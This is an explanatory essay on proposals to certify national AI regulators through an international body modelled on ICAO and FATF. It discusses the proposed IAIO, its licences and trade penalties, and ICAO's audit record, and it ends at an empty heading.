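# International certification of national AI regulators on the model of ICAO and FATF

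## What does it mean to certify a country's AI regulator?

In AI governance, jurisdictional certification means a finding by an international certifying body that a state's regulatory system, rather than a single firm or product, meets agreed standards. Each state would still write its own AI rules and apply them to companies on its territory. The certifying body would audit how well the state does this, and other states would open or close their markets based on the result. No such body exists for AI. The idea comes from civil aviation and anti-money-laundering, where governments have examined one another's regulators for decades.

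Certification is a response to the problem that AI can do harm across borders while the law mostly stops at them. A state's strict rules give it little protection from a dangerous model that comes from abroad. Trager, Harack and colleagues give several examples in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A company can offer a model online to users around the world, or publish it for anyone to copy. A thief can carry a stolen model away on an ordinary storage drive. Someone may design a chemical agent with AI's help in one country and release it in another. They also fear a race to the bottom, in which one government relaxes its rules to give its own firms an edge and its rivals then have a reason to relax theirs.

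States also vary a good deal in how well they apply their rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey by a Beijing-based international organisation, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to handle the risks of advanced AI. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, accountability and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The survey warns against reading it as a ranking, and public documents are weak evidence of what an agency actually does. Still, a certifying body would have to worry most about this pattern, because a country can set up an office much faster than it can learn to test a model.

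In September 2026, more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for mandatory AI testing before release and for common standards. The call, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, also proposed exploring a new international institution that could enable verification. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution, and would rather build up many connected centres of expertise. Certification is one of many options. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to joint research projects.

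Certification is modelled on the work of two existing organisations. The first, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), is a United Nations agency created by a 1944 convention. Its member states agree on technical standards and write them into their own regulations. ICAO considers applying those standards to be each state's sovereign responsibility, but it audits the national authorities that apply them. By January 2025, its audits had covered 187 states.

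The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and over 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. FATF evaluates whole countries, including the United States and Canada in 2026, rather than investigating individual cases. It also publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring while they correct serious weaknesses.

### The model, the firm and the state

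An outsider who has doubts about a foreign AI product could examine the model, the firm that built it or the state that oversees the firm.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. The result applies only to that model, so a new version needs new tests.

Checking the firm means looking at how it organises its work. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes one example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. An independent auditor compares the company's management system with the standard, and a company that passes can show the certificate to customers. Most people in business mean something like this by certification. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a similar purpose for certifying an AI system, which is to let governments, businesses and the public trust that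 it has met agreed thresholds.

Checking the state means examining its national AI regulator, the public authority or authorities that apply its AI rules to firms on its territory. The auditor checks whether the law gives the regulator real powers and whether its staff can use them. Some countries, such as the United States, do not yet have much to audit. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discussed a possible American regulator for frontier AI similar to FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Two months later, Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) still argued that the country needed a dedicated commission, and noted that it could turn out relatively weak or extraordinarily powerful.

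Aviation shows how much it matters whether inspectors assess a product, a company or its regulator. When a foreign airline wants to start flying to New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the civil aviation authority in the airline's home country, under the *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* it has run since 1992. The program does not assess the airline's maintenance and training, or inspect its aircraft and their papers on arrival, which would tell the FAA only about the aircraft inspected. The FAA normally sends a small team, including safety inspectors and a lawyer, to the home country for about a week. The team works through a checklist of eight elements of safety oversight defined by ICAO, including legislation, staff qualifications, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns.

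A country that meets the standards on all eight elements gets Category 1. A country that fails even one gets Category 2, which bars its airlines from starting new services to the United States and holds their existing services at current levels. The assessment does not judge the safety compliance of any particular airline, so a careful airline can be kept from opening a New York route because its government's oversight is poor, while a careless one can be allowed to open it because its government's oversight is good. ICAO gives a similar caution about its own audits. When it announces a significant safety concern about a state, it means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that the standards are in force, not necessarily that there is a particular safety deficiency.

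Auditing the authority is attractive because one audit bears on every airline it licenses, including airlines that do not exist yet. But the outsider has to infer the safety of the aircraft from the quality of the authority, and that inference can make them seem safer or less safe than they are.

### Compute, capability and use

How much an AI scheme would depend on that kind of inference varies with the rule. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are near the limit of current capability and could pose serious risks to public safety. Trager and colleagues use nearly this definition. The World Internet Conference uses a broader one, which includes specialised models and the agents and robots built on them, and sets no threshold of size or computation. Certified states would have to agree on one definition, or their regulators would be applying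 the same rule to different things.

Compute rules limit the chips and computation that developers use to train or run AI, or require reports on them. Trager and colleagues sketch such a rule for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The operator would need a licence, would have to account for every such chip it bought from the manufacturers, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI firms.

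Capability rules impose duties that depend on what a model can do. For example, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommends that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. A regulator that made this binding could block a model that exceeded a threshold, even if little computation had gone into it.

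Use rules are duties and bans that depend on who deploys a model, how, and for what purpose. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one from China, where the internet regulator has since September 2025 required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a machine-readable one that traces the content to the system that made it. A service that omits these labels breaks the law even if another service running the same model complies.

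Outsiders can check a compute rule at least in part, because chips are physical objects. Of the three main inputs to AI (algorithms, data and compute), Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest to control internationally, because two companies cannot possess the same chip at once. A few suppliers make most specialised chips, and few developers can afford the quantities that frontier training takes. A foreign government could compare manufacturers' sales with the data centres that a country declares and ask where any missing chips went. To make this easier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests exploring an ownership registry with a unique number for each piece of AI hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) imagines an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its own auditors, whom states might in time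 admit to their data centres.

Monitoring chips has limits, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that diverted chips will be harder to spot than diverted nuclear material, because they don't give off radiation that border guards can detect. A developer might also split a training run among several sites, each below the threshold. Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they can drastically cut the computation needed for a given ability, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. And running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so a count of chips reveals little about how people use the model.

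A capability rule gives outsiders much less to count. Before release, the model sits on its developer's computers. Some evaluations require only sending the model questions and reading its answers, but others need access to its internal workings or to the environment in which it was trained. A foreign government has no legal power to demand any of this. It may also meet resistance because the same access could reveal trade secrets, which Trager and colleagues give as a main reason for leaving the oversight of firms to their home states. Outsiders are left to assess the national regulator's conduct: which tests it ordered, whether it had anyone who could interpret the results, and what it did when a result was bad.

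Outsiders can check compliance with only some of the rules on how AI is used. Anyone with an account on a Chinese platform can look for the labels on AI-generated content, but cannot easily tell what share of that content lacks them or whether anyone was fined for it. Other uses are entirely hidden from outsiders. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment before it reaches the market, with national authorities sharing in the enforcement. Companies run that software inside their personnel departments, where a foreign observer has no right to inspect it. Sometimes even complete technical evidence does not show whether a use broke the rules. Searching a program for security holes is legitimate work at a security firm but may be the start of a crime elsewhere, and the model's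 activity can be the same in both cases. An authority with investigative powers has to find out who was asking and why.

So the case for certifying regulators is strongest for capability and use rules, where other states depend most on what the national regulator tests, licenses and punishes. Unfortunately, these are also the rules for which auditors have the fewest independent facts to check the regulator's account against.

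### From standard to trade consequence

Certification is a chain of five steps: a standard, an audit, a finding, a public status and a trade consequence. An imaginary country, Lorvia, can show how they connect. It has two AI developers that sell abroad, and it imports all of its advanced chips.

The certifying body's member states set the standard. Suppose they agree that every frontier model must pass a pre-deployment evaluation for dangerous abilities, that the evaluators must be independent of the developer, and that the national regulator must have the power to stop a release. Lorvia's parliament copies these requirements into law and creates an AI office to enforce them.

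Auditors from the certifying body spend some days at that office. They read the statute, interview the staff and ask for the files on the five frontier models that Lorvian firms released in the past year. They do not test the models. The files show that the office has two evaluators and has never run or commissioned a test. It accepted the developers' own reports all five times, and it let one release go ahead even though the report recorded that a safeguard had failed.

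The finding is that Lorvia has the required law but does not apply it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) mentions both ways a state can fail, by having rules that are too lax or by not enforcing them. Lorvia's failure is of the second kind, which reading its statutes would not have revealed. Before the finding becomes final, the office can respond and propose corrections, much as the FAA holds final discussions with an aviation authority before announcing a poor rating.

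The certifying body then gives Lorvia a public status by announcing that it is not certified. Publication lets foreign governments and customers act on the finding without repeating the audit. There could also be an intermediate status. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), countries on the grey list have committed to resolve their deficiencies within agreed timeframes, and Lorvia might get a similar grace period.

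Other states impose the trade consequence, because the certifying body controls no borders. Some of Lorvia's customers have passed a market access condition, a national law that allows trade in specified goods or services only with certified countries. Their businesses can no longer buy Lorvian AI services, and their chip makers can no longer ship to Lorvian data centres. This hurts both Lorvian developers, including the one whose safeguards all worked, and gives them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. If the office then hires evaluators, blocks a release that should be blocked and satisfies a second team of auditors, the markets reopen. If Lorvia's main customers never passed such a law, the announcement may only embarrass it.

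The auditors caught Lorvia because its office kept an accurate file and handed it over. If somebody had removed the page about the failed safeguard, the auditors would have found five clean reports. They might still have objected to the lack of independent tests, but the office could have avoided that objection by commissioning five undemanding ones. Lorvia would then hold a certificate, and foreign customers would rely on models that nobody outside the country had examined. Does auditing the regulator give other states good reason to trust rules they cannot check directly?

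## What exactly has been proposed?

Trager and colleagues published the most detailed design for auditing AI regulators in September 2023. Its twelve authors worked mostly at universities and research institutes, and two were at Microsoft. They call their certifying body the International AI Organization (IAIO). They model it on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, which audits its member states on how well they apply its rules. The IMO cannot punish anyone, but foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that does badly.

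The IAIO would cover civilian AI only. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A company's model is therefore civilian even if it could help someone design a weapon. They also write that the distinction depends on where people apply the technology, which leaves it unclear whether a commercial model stays civilian when an army buys it.

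They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies were building most of the leading systems. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Second, politicians and companies were already discussing rules for commercial AI, so agreement seemed possible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They hope that monitoring methods tested on companies will later be useful for military systems too. But excluding military AI means that a government could avoid the audits by moving a sensitive project into its defence ministry.

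### What the IAIO would do

The IAIO would first work with national regulators and industry to write standards for data centres, AI firms and national regulatory systems. It would then certify states on both their laws and their enforcement. For enforcement, Trager and colleagues suggest judging a country by results, as FATF does with a list of eleven outcomes that a good system against money laundering should achieve. They leave open what the equivalent outcomes for AI would be.

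The IAIO's third task would be to help states that were building a regulator, by lending them experts and arranging assistance from other countries. Trager and colleagues point to the Kyrgyz Republic, where specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave on-site training after an ICAO audit in 2016.

The IAIO could also monitor firms directly, but only for states that asked it to. A small country that may not be able to afford a team to evaluate frontier models could invite the IAIO to examine its developers, while its own authorities would impose any penalties. To be fully compliant, the country would have to show that it acted promptly when the monitors reported problems. In the example of Lorvia, the AI office with two evaluators could have asked for IAIO staff instead of relying on the developers' own reports.

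This service might make a small state's certificate more believable, because outsiders would have examined the models. It would also put the IAIO in the odd position of certifying a regulatory system partly staffed by its own employees. The IAIO would see the least in the states where the risk is probably greatest, since Trager and colleagues expect those that host the most advanced developers to do their own monitoring, partly to protect technical secrets.

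### The three licences

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of rules, under which every certified state would have to run three kinds of licensing.

The first is for models, and would apply to any model whose training took more than a set number of floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The proposal uses 10^24 as an example. Before training began, the developer would have to tell the national regulator about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks, and the regulator would need the technical means to check that the project ran on the declared hardware. Once the model existed, the regulator would also control access to it, including who could export it, copy it or retrain it for new purposes.

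The second licence is for firms that train such models. To get it, a firm would have to show that its systems were secure, follow guidance on sharing models and document that it had kept to the rules.

The third licence is for data centres with about 1,000 or more specialised chips. An operator would have to account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers, maintain strong cybersecurity, and report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. This licence backs up the other two, because a developer that bought enough chips to avoid renting would itself need a data-centre licence.

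The 10^24 figure is fairly low. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares it with the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and with an executive order by President Biden that required reports above 10^26. Other proposed agreements set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times the IAIO figure.

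Even a low threshold goes out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, an ability that took 10^24 operations in 2023 would have taken about 10^23 in 2025, and the model licence would no longer have covered it. Trager and colleagues accept that the threshold would need regular adjustment. The IAIO would therefore have to keep updating its standard, and every certified state would have to update its rules to match.

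### Import bans and export controls

To give the certificate force, Trager and colleagues would have participating states pass two kinds of trade law.

One proposed measure is an import ban, under which a participating state would allow the import or sale of AI products only if their whole supply chain lay in certified countries. Import standards would also require any AI that helped to develop a product to come from a certified jurisdiction, so a machine part designed with an uncertified model might fail them. It is hard to say how a customs officer would know that such a model had been used, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

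The other is an export control. Participating states would refuse to send AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries, and could also withhold models and finished products. Certification would be necessary but not sufficient for these exports, so a government could still refuse chips to a certified rival. A state that expects to be refused whatever its regulator does therefore has less reason to seek certification.

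An import ban hurts states whose firms sell AI abroad, and an export control hurts states that must buy chips, models or cloud computing from others. Lorvia is in both groups, so both laws would hurt it.

### The enforcement clause

Participating states could choose whether to pass such laws. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls this the "basic" version of enforcement. In the "strong" version, a state must write the trade restrictions into its domestic law before it can be certified. The 2023 report treats this requirement as an option that would apply after some lead time. Trager and colleagues are firmer in their shorter summary of the report, where a commitment to the import ban would be one of the standards and a commitment to the export ban could be another.

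The clause is meant to solve a free-rider problem. A state that punishes another loses some trade, but every state benefits from a safer world, including those that did nothing. In an example with invented numbers, six states are certified and Lorvia has lost its certificate. Each of the six earns 2 units a year from AI trade with Lorvia and 10 units from trade with each of the other five.

Under the basic version, a state that bans trade with Lorvia gives up 2 units. If the others also ban it, Lorvia will probably reform, but a state that continues trading benefits from the reform and keeps its 2 units. Each of the six states would therefore prefer to leave the ban to the other five. If they all reason this way, none of them bans trade and Lorvia loses nothing.

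Under the strong version, a state that keeps trading with Lorvia no longer meets the certification standard. It keeps its 2 units, but once the IAIO withdraws its certificate, the other five must stop trading with it and it loses 50. Each state therefore loses less by enforcing the ban. To spare Lorvia, the six would have to act together to change the standard. This is why Trager and colleagues write that avoiding enforcement, rather than enforcement, becomes the collective-action problem.

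The argument depends on the threat being credible. The IAIO has to be willing to decertify a member for trading with Lorvia, and the other five have to give up 10 units each to punish a breach worth 2. Each has a reason to do so if it expects the rest to do the same. If they all expect the breach to be overlooked, it probably will be.

A bigger difficulty is that the clause also binds the remaining members when one of them leaves. Suppose one of the six is a very large market, worth 60 units a year to each of the others, and it leaves the scheme and loses its certificate. A state that stays must cut off the large market, so it loses 60 units and keeps 40 from its four other partners. A state that follows the large market out keeps the 60 and loses the 40, so it is better off leaving. The next state then has even more reason to leave, because staying is worth only 30 units, while leaving is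 worth 70 if the departed states trade with one another.

Trager and colleagues themselves warn that a key state's exit could set off a cascade that reduced the strong agreement to the basic one, or left no agreement at all. They write that the departure of a few key markets might be enough. The clause that keeps small members compliant makes the scheme more fragile when a large one leaves, because without it the remaining members could keep trading with the large market and still exclude Lorvia.

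They add that the strong version would take more political will to launch. In its favour, they note that a similar requirement has worked in parts of maritime regulation, and they cite research finding that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That research supports using trade penalties in general, but it doesn't show whether an AI agreement would survive the loss of its largest market.

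### Other versions of the idea

Earlier in 2023, Ho and colleagues had described a looser body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. Three of them, including Trager, also worked on the IAIO report. Their organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring could be limited to self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could go further and audit states, as ICAO, FATF and the IMO do. The most intrusive option would be to send inspectors to large data centres.

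Ho and colleagues mention import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries as a penalty and suggest making access to AI technology or computing power depend on taking part, but they do not build either into an enforcement clause. The IAIO is essentially a detailed version of the middle option. Ho and colleagues are more openly doubtful that international standard-setting could keep up with AI development, since models that were at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

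In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar builds on the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 group of rich democracies launched this process in May 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. China takes no part in it. Shankar points out that the G7 also created FATF, in 1989, and that FATF's 40 members now include China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. FATF encouraged each country to set up a financial intelligence unit, an office that investigates suspicious payments, and these units work to similar standards. Shankar thinks the new government institutes for AI safety could play the same role for the Hiroshima code.

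That argument is mainly about how a small club can grow and how national agencies can cooperate. Shankar thinks that FATF's country assessments and grey list do not carry over easily to AI. He writes that it might be possible to limit access to advanced AI or cloud computing in countries where its use seems risky, but that the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a gentler suggestion, by Heim and co-authors, that states agree on common rules for overseeing computation and review one another's compliance, as FATF members do, without a formal treaty.

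The later proposal most similar to the IAIO is Haydn Belfield's 2024 plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing large quantities of the most advanced chips. Belfield models this restriction on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside the international safeguards.

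Belfield compares the IAIO, which would monitor jurisdictions, with his own proposed agency, which would monitor projects (firms and their computing clusters) and might eventually inspect them. He rightly describes the difference as a spectrum, because his chip penalty would still fall on the whole state. His agency would at first only check whether companies had published the safety documents they promised.

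Belfield's penalty needs fewer participants than an import ban, since a handful of allied countries control the supply of advanced chips. But it would not work against a state that can make its own chips, and he admits that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms or training methods reduced the need for large clusters.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is further from a scheme for certifying states. Auditors would examine any model above a threshold of computation, along with the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if the risk was unacceptable. A bad finding could therefore pause one project, whereas an IAIO finding would shut out a country's whole industry. The institutes would need much more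 access to developers than the IAIO would.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes that accredited private auditors certify individual AI systems, without assessing governments. Existing international networks would help countries recognise one another's certificates. A firm with a certificate would get easier access to foreign markets and avoid repeated checks. A government would face no penalty if its firms lacked certificates.

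### Has any government adopted it?

No government appears to have adopted jurisdictional certification for AI, either by joining a certifying body or by passing a law that ties market access to certification. Trager and colleagues had hoped that a global summit would start the process and that states would agree on the structure within six months. The early AI summits, which began in Britain in late 2023, led instead to scientific reports, voluntary company commitments and a network of AI safety institutes. The IAIO design also depends on the leading AI states already regulating the technology at home, but in 2026 Americans were still debating what kind of AI regulator to create.

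The nearest thing to government support for an IAIO is the September 2026 call to explore a new international institution. As Komaitis describes it, that institution could enable verification, set standards and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. An IAIO could handle verification and standard-setting, but so could Belfield's agency or a network of testing institutes. An earlier French proposal for a World AI Organization was about setting binding standards for AI systems and auditing those systems, so it too was quite different from a plan to certify states.

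Some smaller pieces of such a system exist. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, collects reports from AI developers under the Hiroshima process and runs an index of countries' progress on its AI recommendation. In its survey of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference looks at whether national compliance reviews or market-access arrangements cover AI services from abroad. A state could build on such arrangements, but they do not require an international finding about the regulator in the service's home country.

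*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats a US export rule as a somewhat encouraging sign that institutions were willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. But the government withdrew the rule in May 2025, which is at least as good a sign that a single government can easily drop such a condition.

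## How does ICAO audit aviation regulators, and has it made flying safer?

The IAIO would do for AI regulators much of what ICAO does for aviation regulators through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. ICAO launched the programme in 1999, replacing voluntary assessments with compulsory audits. Accidents had become more frequent in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and growing air traffic could have led to even more. In 2013 ICAO moved to continuous monitoring. It still carries out full audits, but between them it collects information from states and makes smaller checks.

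### From questions to a score

The audits cover the same eight elements of safety oversight that the FAA checks, which ICAO calls "critical elements". According to ICAO, five of them concern what a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified inspectors, and the manuals and equipment that inspectors need. The other three concern what the state then has to do: check airlines, pilots and others before licensing them, keep inspecting them afterwards, and make sure the problems its inspectors find get fixed.

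Auditors look for these elements in eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and airports. They use a standard list of protocol questions, each covering one element in one area. A question about surveillance of aircraft operations, for instance, might be whether the regulator regularly checks that airlines still meet the conditions of their certificates. The 2020 edition of the list has 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024.

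Before an audit, the state assesses itself against the questions and uploads its evidence to an ICAO website. ICAO uses this material to decide how long the visit should last and which specialists to send. Many of the specialists are on loan from other countries' aviation authorities.

On site, the auditors try to confirm that the regulator does what its documents describe. If they cannot get enough evidence that the state complies, they mark the relevant audit question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The state then draws up a corrective action plan. To close the finding, it has to resolve every deficiency the auditors listed, and ICAO has to verify the evidence. ICAO can check from its headquarters that a state has adopted a missing regulation. To check that a state has fixed a neglected inspection programme, it would normally send a validation mission, a return visit focused on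 the problems from the earlier audit.

ICAO turns the answers into a score called effective implementation (EI):

EI (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, perhaps because it designs and builds no aircraft. If the auditors find 490 of the remaining 700 satisfactory, the country's EI is 490 ÷ 700, or 70%. Each of the other 210 questions produces a finding. If the country corrects 35 of these findings and ICAO confirms the corrections, its EI rises to 525 ÷ 700, or 75%.

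Every question counts the same, so those five points could come from better filing or from better inspections of aircraft. A group of experts who reviewed the programme noted in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* that questions about documentation bear less directly on safety than some others, and recommended prioritising about a fifth to a quarter of the questions. ICAO now calculates a separate score for priority questions, and another for the three elements that concern what a state does in practice. Two countries with the same overall EI can differ a lot on both scores.

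The experts also worried about scores going out of date. ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024. At that pace, it would need more than 15 years to re-audit all 187 states it has audited, although it chooses states by risk rather than in strict rotation. A regulator can lose its best inspectors in far less time. The programme's new head sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, according to ICAO's programme newsletter, *Insight* (2026), but ICAO has not yet decided on any.

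### What the auditors have found

Between 2014 and 2024, the global average EI rose from 62.47% to 68.67% across the 159 states that had received at least one audit or other check under continuous monitoring. In a paper for its Assembly, ICAO (2025) put the average at the end of 2024 slightly lower, at 67.71%. Some of the change may come from revisions to the audit questions, because ICAO recalculates every score when it amends them. Still, states improved on all eight elements.

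| Critical element | What a state needs | EI in 2014 (%) | EI in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that gives the regulator its powers | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | Detailed rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system and functions | Authorities with clear duties, staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
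| Guidance and tools | Procedures, information and equipment for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone starts an aviation activity | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Follow-up and enforcement until the problem is gone | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States made most of their progress on the first five elements, which cover what they have to set up. The average gain was 9.6 percentage points on those five and only 3.7 on the last three. The gap between law and enforcement is widest in West and Central Africa. The region's average score for legislation rose from 67.9% to 82.6%, which is above the global average, but its score for resolving safety issues rose only from 28.5% to 35.7%.

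A gap like this can be a sign of paper compliance, which means adopting the required laws and offices without enforcing them, but it need not come from bad faith. A parliament can copy a model law in one session, while surveillance needs trained inspectors year after year. According to ICAO, governments in 45% of states do not make sure that their aviation or accident-investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, a task made harder by higher pay in the industry. The same share of states lacks a complete programme for checking that airlines continue to comply. About 40% lack procedures for imposing escalating penalties, such as fines and then suspensions, on airlines that leave problems unfixed. An AI regulator would similarly have to compete with AI companies for evaluators.

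States' scores can also fall. Comparing successive audits over the ten years, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a state's score rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain as a sign that the programme works. But between 2022 and 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains. The experts found that the 46 audits from 2013 to 2017 lowered 27 scores and raised only 17.

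The global average kept rising even though so many audits lowered scores, probably because states also gain points between audits. A validation mission rechecks questions that the state failed, so it usually raises the score. A full audit also rechecks questions that the state passed last time, and the state will have got worse on some of them.

Nigeria is a recent example of a large gain between audits. African Pilot's *Nigerian Airports Take a Major Leap as ICAO Recognises Safety Advancements* (2026) reports that the country's EI rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after a validation mission in April 2026. Its score for airports alone rose from 57.5% after a 2023 audit to a preliminary 95.16%. The gain reflected a real change, since Nigeria had by then certified all five of its international airports for the first time. But only another full audit could show whether it had also kept up what it was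 already doing well in 2023.

ICAO reported that the average EI reached 69% in 2025 and that states were still weakest at resolving safety issues, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out surveillance. Auditors issued 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. From August 2026, they also have new questions about safety management, the systems that airlines and other companies use to spot and reduce their own risks. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors for this, partly to help them tell whether people actually use a formal process.

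### Urgent warnings

ICAO issues a finding called a significant safety concern when a state lets an airline, airport or other operator work below minimum standards, creating an immediate safety risk. A low EI does not by itself lead to this finding. ICAO gives the technical details to the state's aviation authority so that it can correct the problem, and to all other member states so that they can protect themselves.

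ICAO identified 11 of these concerns between 2022 and 2024, and states resolved five. At the end of 2024, nine were still open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new concern in 2025.

If ICAO has doubts about a state between audits, it can send a mandatory information request for documents or answers about the state's oversight. If the state misses the deadline, or its reply is incomplete or unclear, ICAO can issue a finding or even a significant safety concern. ICAO sent four requests between 2022 and 2024 and closed them all satisfactorily, then sent two more in 2025. Postponed audits are a persistent problem, because states often ask for a delay too late for ICAO to prepare an audit of another country instead. An advisory group recommended a similar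 escalation against states that postpone, and ICAO's audit manual now covers this.

When auditors warn that they are about to raise a significant safety concern, some states avoid it by withdrawing the permits of the operators involved. This removes the immediate danger, but the expert group warned that the danger could return unless the state also built up its regulator. A government could respond to a bad audit of its AI regulator in the same way. In the example of Lorvia, the AI office could suspend the model whose safeguard had failed and still have nobody able to test the next one.

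### Who supplies the penalty?

ICAO cannot ground an airline or close a route. Penalties come from governments that control access to large aviation markets, especially the United States and the European Union.

The FAA rates countries against ICAO's standards, but it sends its own assessors and reaches its own conclusions instead of using ICAO's scores. Its notice *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) describes those standards as presumptively binding on member states because they signed the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO. The United States can therefore present a downgrade as enforcing a rule that the other country has already accepted. The FAA's test is also stricter than an average score, because a country could do fairly well on ICAO's questions and still get a Category 2 rating for a single failing.

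The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add new ones, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, but they had to stop selling seats under their own flight codes on Mexican partners' aircraft. The FAA helped the Mexican regulator correct its failings and restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade.

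The airlines bore most of the cost, although the FAA had found fault with the regulator. Any pressure they put on their government may not last once the rating returns. Mexico had already lost Category 1 in 2010, when the FAA promised technical assistance to help it recover, Flight Safety Foundation reported. Small countries with a big tourist trade can face the same freeze, as Costa Rica did in 2019, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019).

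The EU's penalty is harsher than that of the United States. Its Air Safety List bans airlines from flying to, from or over EU territory, while the United States only freezes existing services. The EU created the list in December 2005 after a series of fatal crashes, including some involving airlines from Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. According to Flight Safety Foundation, investigators had found that inadequate oversight by operators and authorities was a common factor.

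The EU can ban a single airline or, if a country's regulator cannot meet its international obligations, every airline from that country. Most bans are of the second type. *EU updates Air Safety List* (European Commission, 2024) reports 129 banned airlines, 100 of them from 15 countries with inadequate oversight. *What airlines are on the EU blacklist and what is means* (Wood, 2026) gives a total of 154 by July 2026 and counts 16 such countries. The EU also lists airlines that do not fly to Europe, to warn people who might use them elsewhere.

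The European Commission argues that the threat of a listing changes how governments behave, because countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. The Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) likewise calls the list a strong incentive for other countries. This is plausible, but the Commission runs the list, so it is not a neutral judge of it. Governments that improved under the threat might also have improved anyway.

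Both penalties are easier to enforce than an AI import ban would be, because an aircraft has to land at an airport, where the authorities can see which country certified its operator.

### Have the audits reduced accidents?

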